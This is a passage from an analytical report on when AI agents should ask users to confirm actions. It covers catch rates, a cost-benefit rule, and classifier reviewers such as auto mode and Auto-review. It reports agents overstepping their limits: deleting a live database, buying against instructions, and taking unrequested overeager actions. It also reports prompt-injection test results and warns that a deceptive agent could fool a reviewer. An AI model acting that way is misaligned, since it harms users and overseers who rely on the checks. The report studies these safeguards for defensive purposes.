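The airport call shows why catch rates are an imperfect measure of attention. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, but many people would be glad of a call to confirm their flight, so someone who allowed it may have read the request and liked the idea. Excluding the call raises the catch rate to 68%. Testers who want to measure attention should plant actions that nobody could want, such as a payment to the wrong person.

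A second group had a model handle eight routine actions automatically and saw only the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group refused 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the first group, even though having fewer requests might have let people pay more attention to each. Eighteen short requests may be too few to tire anyone, in which case removing eight would make little difference.

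A third group first set their own rules for when the agent should ask, then refused only one in three of the unrequested actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a product team can't use reported feelings of control to measure how well its users are protected.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The results of the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest one reason why the catch rates of 60% and 13.6% differ so much.

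| Test | What people saw | How many requests were bad | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | A command | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Yan, everyday tasks | A plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, office tasks | A short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, office tasks | The action's consequences and the history behind them | 6 of 12 | 76% |

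People caught the fewest bad requests in the test where bad requests were rarest. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare, and they call for studies that vary how often such requests occur.

The tests also differed in ways other than rarity. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, while people in the other two tests only had to judge requests. The requests in those two tests were also easier to understand, since "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is plain English and a dangerous command may look like any other line of code. The tests can't show how much each difference contributed to the results.

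Neither 13.6% nor two thirds is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of bad payments that real users stop. Yan's participants supervised a single scripted day, spent no money of their own and finished in about 11 minutes. A real user might book travel with an agent for months before it makes its first serious mistake. Nobody has published a catch rate for that situation.

### How a product team could measure it

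A company with a browser agent could collect this evidence itself. It would recruit users who agree to occasional tests without knowing what form they take. In each test, the application would show a request with one important detail changed, such as a deposit of $460 where the host asked for $400, or a payee the user had never heard of. It would hold the real payment until the user answered, then reveal the test and show the correct request, so that users who refused the altered one could still make the payment.

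The number of people needed is manageable. If about half of users catch a planted error, a company would need about 385 people, each seeing one, to measure the rate to within five percentage points. To learn whether attention declines, it could randomly assign people to see the planted request early or late. With about 105 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a decline as large as the one from 17% to 5%. Detecting a smaller decline would take more people. As with confirmation recall, the company should report payments, messages and deletions separately.

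The tests could change the behaviour they measure. A user who has just failed one will probably read the next few requests more closely, so only the first planted request gives a clean measurement. The extra care might be welcome, but after too many tests, users would learn that alarming requests are usually fake and might then approve a real one.

Measuring response times is an easier check that requires no deception. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request when they had to approve every action. If most users approve a payment in under a second, they can't have read the amount, payee and refund terms. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that the user did read them, because they may have been looking at something else.

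## Calculating when a confirmation is worth its cost

A product team with an estimate of its users' catch rate can work out whether a confirmation saves them more than it costs. The agent should ask when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the proposed action is wrong |
| L | The loss if a wrong action goes ahead |
| d | The catch rate |
| c | The cost of one interruption |
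| f | The chance that the user rejects a right action |
| B | The benefit lost when that happens |

If an action has probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss L, then an agent that acts without asking causes an expected loss of p·L. If it asks, the user stops a share d of the wrong actions, which saves p·d·L on average. But each request takes the user some time, and the user sometimes refuses an action that was right.

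Suppose first that users never refuse a correct action (f = 0), and that a request takes 15 seconds of time worth $60 an hour, so c is $0.25. Asking is then worthwhile when p·L exceeds c ÷ d.

| User | Catch rate | Expected loss (p·L) that justifies asking | For a $400 deposit, ask if the agent errs more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | $0.25 | 1 time in 1,600 |
| Yan's participants | 60% | $0.42 | 1 time in 960 |
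| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | $1.84 | 1 time in 218 |
| The same testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $5.00 | 1 time in 80 |

The 13.6% and 5% rates come from the coding experiment in the previous section, so they are only illustrative for payments. When users read confirmations poorly, the threshold rises because asking them achieves less, even though the action is just as dangerous.

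Mistaken refusals can cost more than the interruption. Yan's participants refused 6% of the actions their task required. If an agent is wrong about 1% of deposits on flats and users catch 60% of those errors, asking about a $400 deposit saves $2.40 on average. But if a mistaken refusal loses the user a flat they value at $50 more than the next best one, a 6% refusal rate costs $2.97 per request on average, and asking does more harm than good. If a "Change something" button lets the user sort out the misunderstanding for $5 worth of trouble, refusals cost only $0.30 per request and asking is clearly worthwhile.

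### Asking, acting and doing nothing

The rule is similar to one in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a user's emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. This produced two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two and acted above the higher one.

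Doing nothing is also an option for the deposit. Suppose the right booking is worth $50 to the user and a wrong one loses $400. If the user catches every error, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is between 0.06% and 99.5%. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors, the agent should ask only when that chance is between about 0.5% and 12.6%. Above 12.6%, the user would miss too many errors, so the agent should not propose the payment until it has learned more.

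An agent can learn more by asking a clarifying question earlier. A question about the number of guests can lower p before the agent reaches the pay button, whereas a confirmation can only stop some of the errors that remain. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model list what the user might want, simulate the possible answers to a question and estimate how much they would improve its choice. The model asked only if the estimated improvement exceeded the cost to the user. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

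Other researchers have derived close variants of the confirmation rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume the person is always right, which gives the perfect-reader case, where the agent should ask when p is greater than c ÷ L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes a fixed error rate after human review, so a reviewer can make a very accurate system worse. A user can add this kind of error by editing a booking's dates, but not by only approving or rejecting the booking.

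Horvitz's calculation covers a single decision. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place checks in a long task so that users spend the least time confirming work, tracing errors and waiting for the agent to redo steps. In the paper's experiment with simulated agents, 39 of 48 people preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The method assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, so it is less suitable for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for a flat.

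The $0.25 also covers only the time spent answering. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts notifying the person, answering and waiting as separate costs. Waiting may matter most for the flat, because another guest could book it before the user replies. An agent loses less by asking early if it has other work to do, such as looking up the older booking while the user reads the message to the host. When several agents share one person, each question can also hold up the others. In simulations, coordinating the agents' questions cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

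### When nobody knows how often the agent is wrong

The hardest quantity to estimate is usually p. Asking the agent how confident it is may not help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' confidence from how often they chose to act on predictions about matters such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations tested. GPT‑5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to the actual 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but a model that has misread a page can still be highly confident in a wrong answer.

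Estimating p from the refusal rate understates it when users are inattentive. If users refuse 1% of payments, catch 13.6% of the wrong ones and never refuse a correct one, the agent gets about 7.4% of payments wrong.

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from the error rate in published tests and updating it with each success or failure. This takes a lot of data when errors are rare. After 100 payments without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, so the expected loss on a $400 deposit could be $12. A team would need about 650 consecutive correct payments to show that the rate is below the 1-in-218 threshold in the table, and somebody would have to check each one.

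### What one request costs the next

The rule doesn't account for the possibility that each routine request may make the user less attentive to later ones. Suppose the agent wrongly proposes a $2,000 payment. Early in a session, when the user catches 17% of such errors, asking for confirmation saves $340 on average. After 50 routine requests, when the user catches only 5%, it saves $100. The routine requests have therefore cost the user an average of $240, or $4.80 each, in addition to the time they took.

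This assumes that a bad payment is certain to follow. If the next $2,000 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, each routine request costs only about five cents in lost attention. With five such payments to come, it costs 24 cents, about the same as the 15 seconds of the user's time. To include this cost, a designer can multiply the chance of error, the loss and the expected fall in the catch rate for each later request, then add the results to the right-hand side of the rule. The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate how much any one person's attention declines, for the reasons given in the previous section.

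In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the decision. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) applies the idea to unnecessary security prompts and discusses taxing the use of people's attention. Prompts in one product can also make people less attentive to those in another. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. The effect was stronger when the two messages looked more alike, so a payment request should look different from a routine notification.

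Records from a network of community health centres suggest that clinicians' acceptance of reminders depends more on how many they see per visit and how often those reminders repeat than on how many months they have been seeing them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting one, and clinicians who saw more repeats also accepted fewer. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study was observational, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision.

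If reviewers' attention runs out, asking about every action can be less safe than asking about only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. Asking about all 125 coding actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about only the riskiest 64% let through 42%. This pattern follows from the assumed fatigue, so it supports measuring users' attention but doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

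The catch rate may also fall as agents improve. In an image-search experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people in such experiments mainly become less willing to report a target, but can still recognize one about as well as before. If approvals work the same way, a catch rate measured when half the requests are bad will overstate how often people catch bad requests from an agent that is nearly always right.

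### The loss that remains after asking

An action can still be dangerous even when a confirmation is clearly worth its cost. Suppose a $10,000 payment (L) has a 1% chance of being wrong (p) and the user catches 13.6% of errors (d). Asking costs $0.25 and saves $13.60 on average, but the remaining expected loss, p·(1 − d)·L, is $86.40, down from only $100.

A better confirmation request reduces the expected loss, but perhaps not by enough. At the 76% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best interface, $24 of expected loss would remain. The user would have to catch 95% of errors to reduce it to $5. The designer has to decide separately whether the remaining loss is acceptable and, if it isn't, add another safeguard such as a spending cap.

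Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its classifier did far better than its testers. This fits the calculation, because when L is large enough, even a weak check is worth 15 seconds, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

### Losses that are hard to price

A mistake can hurt people who never see the confirmation request. Suppose a wrong cancellation costs the user a $50 fee and the host a $300 booking. With a 0.3% chance of error, the user's expected loss is $0.15, too little to justify asking a user who catches 60% of errors. Including the host's loss raises the total to $1.05, which is enough to justify asking. A company that estimates L from its own users' complaints will miss such losses.

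For some harms, such as revealing a medical condition to an employer, any price would be arbitrary. The designer can instead calculate the price at which asking breaks even. If the chance of error is 0.1% and users catch 60% of errors, asking is worthwhile when the harm is worse than losing about $417. Most people could say whether a disclosure is worse than that without putting an exact price on it.

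Expected loss also doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of losing $500 from a 0.01% chance of losing $50,000, since both come to $5. The larger loss might ruin a household that could absorb the smaller one. It would be reasonable to set a lower expected-loss threshold for confirming the larger payment, and to want more protection than a confirmation.

Some users like to be asked. A designer could subtract the value of this from c, but if it came to more than $0.25, the rule would have the agent ask before every click, even harmless ones. In Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, one participant said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself." Because preferences differ, it makes sense to let users choose, as Horvitz's LookOut did by letting them set the thresholds. An agent could let users add confirmations freely, but it should be more cautious about letting them remove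 those that protect other people.

### The flat booking in numbers

The chances and losses below are invented, and the table assumes that the user never refuses a right action.

| Step | Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss | Ask at a 60% catch rate? | Ask at 13.6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 0.1% | $20 | $0.02 | No | No |
| Send the message | 1% | $30 | $0.30 | No | No |
| Pay the deposit | 1% | $400 | $4.00 | Yes | Yes |
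| Cancel the only older booking | 0.5% | $250 | $1.25 | Yes | No |
| Cancel one of two older bookings | 5% | $250 | $12.50 | Yes | Yes |

At a catch rate of 5%, only the ambiguous cancellation would still justify a confirmation request. This is a good reason not to use up the user's attention on confirming sign-ins and cookie banners before the agent reaches the deposit.

The message doesn't justify a confirmation by this calculation, although OpenAI's fixed list requires one. If confirmations catch 60% of mistakes, asking is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than about $42. A message saying "Running ten minutes late" would rarely do that much damage, but one containing the user's phone number might if it went to a stranger.

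We can also use these numbers to decide whether to combine the deposit and the cancellation in one request. Combining them saves $0.25. If two older bookings fit the description, $16.50 of expected loss depends on the user's answer, so separate requests are better if judging both at once lowers the catch rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. With only one older booking, separate requests are better only if the catch rate falls by nearly five points or more. The agent should therefore ask about the cancellation separately when it could have picked the wrong booking.

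## Replacing repeated approval with other safeguards

Every routine approval request uses up some of the attention a user needs for important ones, so product teams have looked for ways to ask less often. An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan once. Designers can also make its actions easy to undo, limit them in advance, or have a second AI model review them in the user's place.

### Approving a plan

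Claude Code can show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

People may read a plan more carefully than a single request, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Suppose users object to 3% of individual decisions, whether those appear in a plan or in separate requests. A plan with 16 independent decisions would then have a 39% chance of including at least one they object to (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), even if they read it no more carefully.

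Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent hasn't started on it, and users may reject a plan just to revise it. In one version of Claude in Chrome, the user clicks "Make changes" to reject a plan and then tells the agent what to do differently. Anthropic did not report testing how closely users read plans. A tester could do this by planting a bad step in some plans and counting how often users object to it.

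Plan approval is most useful for catching a bad approach. If the agent proposed cancelling the older booking before looking for a new flat, the user could swap the two steps. Details the agent finds later, such as the price, still need a separate decision.

In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, the agent's plan lists the websites it may use and the approach it will take. Anthropic requires the agent to ask before it uses another site or changes its approach. The agent also checks with the user before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

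Software can enforce the list of sites by comparing web addresses. A change of approach is harder for software to detect, so the agent has to notice it. If the user approved "book a flat near the station" and the only one left is two kilometres away, the agent might decide that's near enough. A designer can reduce the problem by turning the plan's conditions into limits that software can check, such as a maximum distance, and asking the user again before the agent exceeds one.

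Anthropic has dropped the plan from the newer side panel. The agent may ask a question or two before it starts work, and either the user or a second model reviews its actions.

### Making actions harmless or reversible

Actions that can't do lasting damage don't need anyone's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents inside OpenAI. The agents took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, where they could read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. Under manual approval, only the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

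By the same reasoning, Claude Code edits files inside the user's project folder without prior review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes afterwards.

A sandbox protects only what lies outside it, and users tend to let more in over time. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. Each click on "always allow" widens the agent's access, and products have no systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, the coding company Replit's agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

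Everyday tasks have their own versions of undo:

| Safeguard | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sending | The application holds a message for, say, ten minutes, and the user can stop it | The user doesn't look in time |
| Recoverable deletion | The agent moves files to a bin instead of erasing them | Nobody misses the file until the bin has been emptied |
| Draft-only access | The agent can write messages but has no means of sending them | The user sends every message personally, perhaps without reading it |

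Claude in Chrome's ban on permanent deletion, for example, gives the user a chance to recover whatever the agent removes.

Delayed sending is a form of confirmation in which the user approves a message by not cancelling it. It suits messages such as "Running ten minutes late", where a mistake does little harm, but users will probably catch fewer errors than if the agent waited for their approval.

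These methods offer little protection for a payment. Once the $400 has reached the host, the user depends on the host, the rental site or the bank to get it back. A message is even harder to undo once the host has read it, because the host may already have turned another guest away. Holding the payment for an hour would give the user time to object, but someone else could book the flat in that hour. A refundable rate comes closest to making the booking reversible, but it often costs more and works only if the user notices the mistake before the deadline.

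### Setting limits in advance

If a payment can't be undone, a designer can still limit its size and destination. A spending cap of $430 would block the payment if the deposit rose to $460. A list of approved recipients could allow payment through the rental site but not to a bank account mentioned in a message. Ordinary code can enforce both limits, so they hold even when the agent has misunderstood the task or followed planted instructions. However, the agent could still book the wrong flat through the rental site for $400.

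Limits on an agent's purchases work only if the software handling the payment receives them. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user had connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that standing permission still covers checkout. The shop fills the order because the permission is valid and the company that runs the agent never passed on the instruction not to buy.

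Luitel proposes that this company turn each request into specific limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them digitally. The shop would check the signed limits before completing an order. If the agent passed part of the task to another agent, the same limits would apply to the second agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the system of signed authorisations described earlier, provides some of this. Its records can show which limits the user approved and what information each participant in the sale received. The protocol does not specify who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

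Products are starting cautiously, with the user approving each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that hides the user's card details from the agent. For every purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then must complete a security check. OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

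Replacing approval of each booking with one broad approval would be a large step. A user who approves "any flat in the old town that weekend, up to $430" has agreed to every flat that fits, including some they would have turned down on sight. The cap limits the cost of a mistake but doesn't make one less likely. Mistakes may even become more common, because the user no longer sees the checkout page, where they might have noticed wrong dates or a non-refundable rate.

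The user can narrow the range of purchases an approval covers by adding conditions, such as free cancellation and a minimum rating. The approval also needs a total budget and an expiry date. An agent with a limit of $50 per purchase and no total budget could make 20 purchases overnight and spend $1,000.

If a suitable flat turns up at $435 while the user is asleep, the agent should wait and leave a message, even though the flat may be gone by morning. The user still sets the limits and decides any case that falls outside them.

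*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two safeguards for dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Users write Custom Rules in advance to set their preferences for what dots may do, and a separate check takes place before dots act.

### Having a second model review the action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the company's action classifier as a research preview in March 2026. The published design has three stages:

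1. Safe actions pass. These include reading files, editing the project and anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
2. The classifier reviews everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If that flags an action, it reconsiders the action with written reasoning.
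3. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

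This protection also keeps useful information from the classifier. In the flat example, the classifier would receive the instruction "cancel the older booking" and a command to cancel a specific booking number, but not the page showing that the user has two older bookings.

Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
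|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real actions came from Anthropic's own employees. The second look cuts mistaken blocks from about 85 to 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through more dangerous actions. Anthropic could instead have asked the user whenever the two judgements disagreed, but that would have meant about 81 requests for every 1,000 harmless actions and brought back much of the fatigue that auto mode was supposed to remove.

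The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the test covered only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused at the time or that someone had flagged later. It left out any that were too subtle for anyone to notice, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

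When nearly all actions are safe, most blocks can be mistakes even if the classifier rarely blocks a safe action. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This is why a block makes the agent look for another approach instead of ending the session.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

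The same mistake could happen with the flat. A user who says "sort out my bookings" has mentioned cancelling but hasn't agreed to cancelling a room.

Under auto mode's written rule, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This suits coding better than shopping, because a programmer can name the file to delete, but someone who asks an agent to find a flat wants it to choose. Applied strictly, the rule would block nearly every purchase, while a looser rule would require the classifier to predict which choices the user would accept.

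OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, applies only when a Codex agent requests to act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox's limits stay the same, but a reviewing agent decides on these requests instead of the user. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, agents made 720 such requests, of which the reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agents found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times rather than a possible 720.

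Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. This figure can't be compared directly with the 83% for Anthropic's auto mode, which was measured on real actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

A classifier can also pass doubtful cases to the user. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a reviewer for Amazon's coding tool that approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and refers uncertain ones to the user. Kiro's users had approved 97.1% of requests in the week studied, almost the same rate as in Claude Code. How well this works depends on how reliably the model detects its own uncertainty. If it confidently mistook a related instruction for consent, the user would not be asked.

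### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

The flagged Claude Code sessions described earlier offer some evidence from ordinary work. Serious unrequested harm was more common in those with manual approval (6.3%) than in those in auto mode (2.4%). The grading model scored how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, and auto mode did better at every level of severity.

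However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had switched it on themselves and may have been more experienced.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic did not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 20 in each involved serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Session length could bias the comparison the other way, since auto mode sessions may run longer and have more chances to go wrong.

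Anthropic could have made a fairer comparison by changing the default for a random half of its users a month before the rest.

Tests with simulated attacks are better controlled. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without any reviewer, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the classifier added.

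The results for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol are more informative on that point. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after the test.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, looked for failures in auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so Anthropic hadn't simply patched the known examples.

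For browsing, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that professionally written attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 3.8% of cases without extra safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic added the classifier and a separate scan for planted instructions. The announcement gives no comparable rate for honest mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong host.

### The change of default

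On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had set a different default kept it. Later that month, the same mechanism began approving actions in Claude in Chrome. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on the same three plans.

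By December, the starting mode in current versions of Claude Code no longer depended on the user's plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Users can still write rules that make the agent ask before using a particular tool, and these apply in every mode.

OpenAI released Auto-review as an option in April. In May, the user was still the default reviewer in Codex, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). Amazon's Kiro added its reviewer in November.

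Defaults matter because many people never change them. In August, Claude Code's approval requests went from on by default to off by default, so users who want them now have to turn them back on.

### What users still confirm when browsing and shopping

Browser agents have kept more of their confirmations than coding agents, especially for money.

| Product | What still needs the user | What can go ahead without asking |
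|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Each booking and payment, and other commitments that are hard to undo | Visits to websites, depending on the user's settings |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | No purchases |
| Claude in Chrome with automatic approval | Purchases, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations and changing permission settings | Other actions that pass the classifier, which can include messages |

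ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers and can keep working after the user leaves. When it launched in the summer of 2026, it could not sign in to websites or make payments. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advised users to check the website, recipient, item or reservation details, and any price change before confirming.

Since 25 August, users have been able to type their login details into a secure form, and ChatGPT's browser can then stay signed in for later tasks. They can also let it open websites without asking. But that permission doesn't cover what the agent does on a site, and users still confirm each booking and payment, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

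Anthropic's permissions guide bars the agent from making any purchases, while its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, says purchases "wait for you". Under either description, the agent can't complete a purchase without the user.

Some Anthropic customers are stricter about messages than Claude in Chrome's automatic approval. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own code but checks each review the agent writes of a colleague's work before it goes out.

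### The case against handing over the decision

With auto mode, a company's model decides what the user would have wanted. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can do this reliably, because the request often lacks the necessary information. If a user writes "cancel the older booking", even a more capable model couldn't tell from those words that one of two older bookings is for a family wedding. This is a strong argument for asking the user when a request is ambiguous and the stakes are high.

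They also argue that people express their intentions more reliably than a model can infer them. This is convincing for a spending cap, which the user sets deliberately, but less so for the fiftieth request in a session. An approval expresses what the user wants only if the user has read the request, and most of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Their appeal to industry practice soon became outdated. They found that, as of April 2026, none of 21 widely used systems relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Four months later, Claude Code by default left most such judgements to a model, with the user as a fallback.

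Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic writes the classifier's default rules, chooses how to measure its errors and sells the agent that the classifier reviews. Apollo and Trajectory Labs provided some outside scrutiny, but both worked with Anthropic, and their tests covered attacks rather than how often the classifier misjudges what ordinary users want.

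A classifier's mistakes may also be more uniform than people's. If it tends to treat "clean up" as permission to delete, it will do so for everyone who uses the phrase. Users may not find out until something is missing, because they never see the actions the classifier allows.

The new default reduces protection most for users who already reviewed every action carefully, unless they switch back. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for these users.

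Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes actions personally. This is consistent with its evidence about inattentive testers, as long as such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the business software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

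## Settling who bears the loss in law

Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, considers himself responsible for whatever his agent does. In law, however, the loss from a mistake can fall on the user, the seller, the bank or the agent's vendor, and different rules govern the dealings between them.

Suppose a user asks for a flat from Friday 12 to Sunday 14 June. The agent books the right flat for the following weekend, 19 to 21 June, and pays the $400 deposit. The host, Ana Ruiz, refuses to refund it. There are three versions of what happened just before the payment:

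- **Clear request:** the agent showed the dates 19 to 21 June, and the user clicked "Pay $400" without noticing the error.
- **Unclear request:** the agent wrote "The next step is needed for your booking", and the user clicked "OK".
- **No request:** the agent paid without asking.

As of April 2026, no court had ruled on a purchase that an agent made against its user's wishes, according to the online guide State of AI (2026). The guide also found no specific guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the US rules on consumer payments, or from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In November, Chargeflow (2026), a company that helps merchants contest disputed payments, still listed no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. Forkast reports that in March 2026 the FTC declared existing law sufficient to cover agents, so the deposit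 falls under rules that legislators wrote with people in mind. The table is therefore a prediction from the wording of those rules.

| Question | Clear request | Unclear request | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the booking bind the user under US law? | Very likely | Probably | Probably |
| Is the payment authorised under US law? | Very likely | Probably | Probably, if the user gave the agent the card |
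| Is it authorised under EU law? | Yes | Yes, if the user approved the amount and payee with the bank | Doubtful, unless the user consented in advance |
| How strong is a claim against the vendor? | Weak | Stronger | Strongest, unless the user had switched requests off |

### Whether the booking binds the user

The main US statute on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

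Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. If the rental site accepts bookings automatically, the booking for 19 to 21 June can be valid in all three versions, including the one where the agent never asked. The section also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person, such as a host who accepts each booking herself.

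Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. The host must also show that the agent's act counts as the user's. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment includes acts of the person's electronic agent, which it calls a "tool". The comment gives the example of a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches certain levels. A user could object that an AI agent that books the wrong weekend, unlike this computer, isn't doing what its user set it to do.

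The objection is stronger if a court treats the AI as an agent in the legal sense, like an employee who buys things for a company. An employee's purchase binds the company only if the company gave the employee authority to make it, or appeared to outsiders to have done so. An instruction to book 12 to 14 June gives no authority to book another weekend. But courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI systems when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine published its article *The Next AI Frontier* in October 2025.

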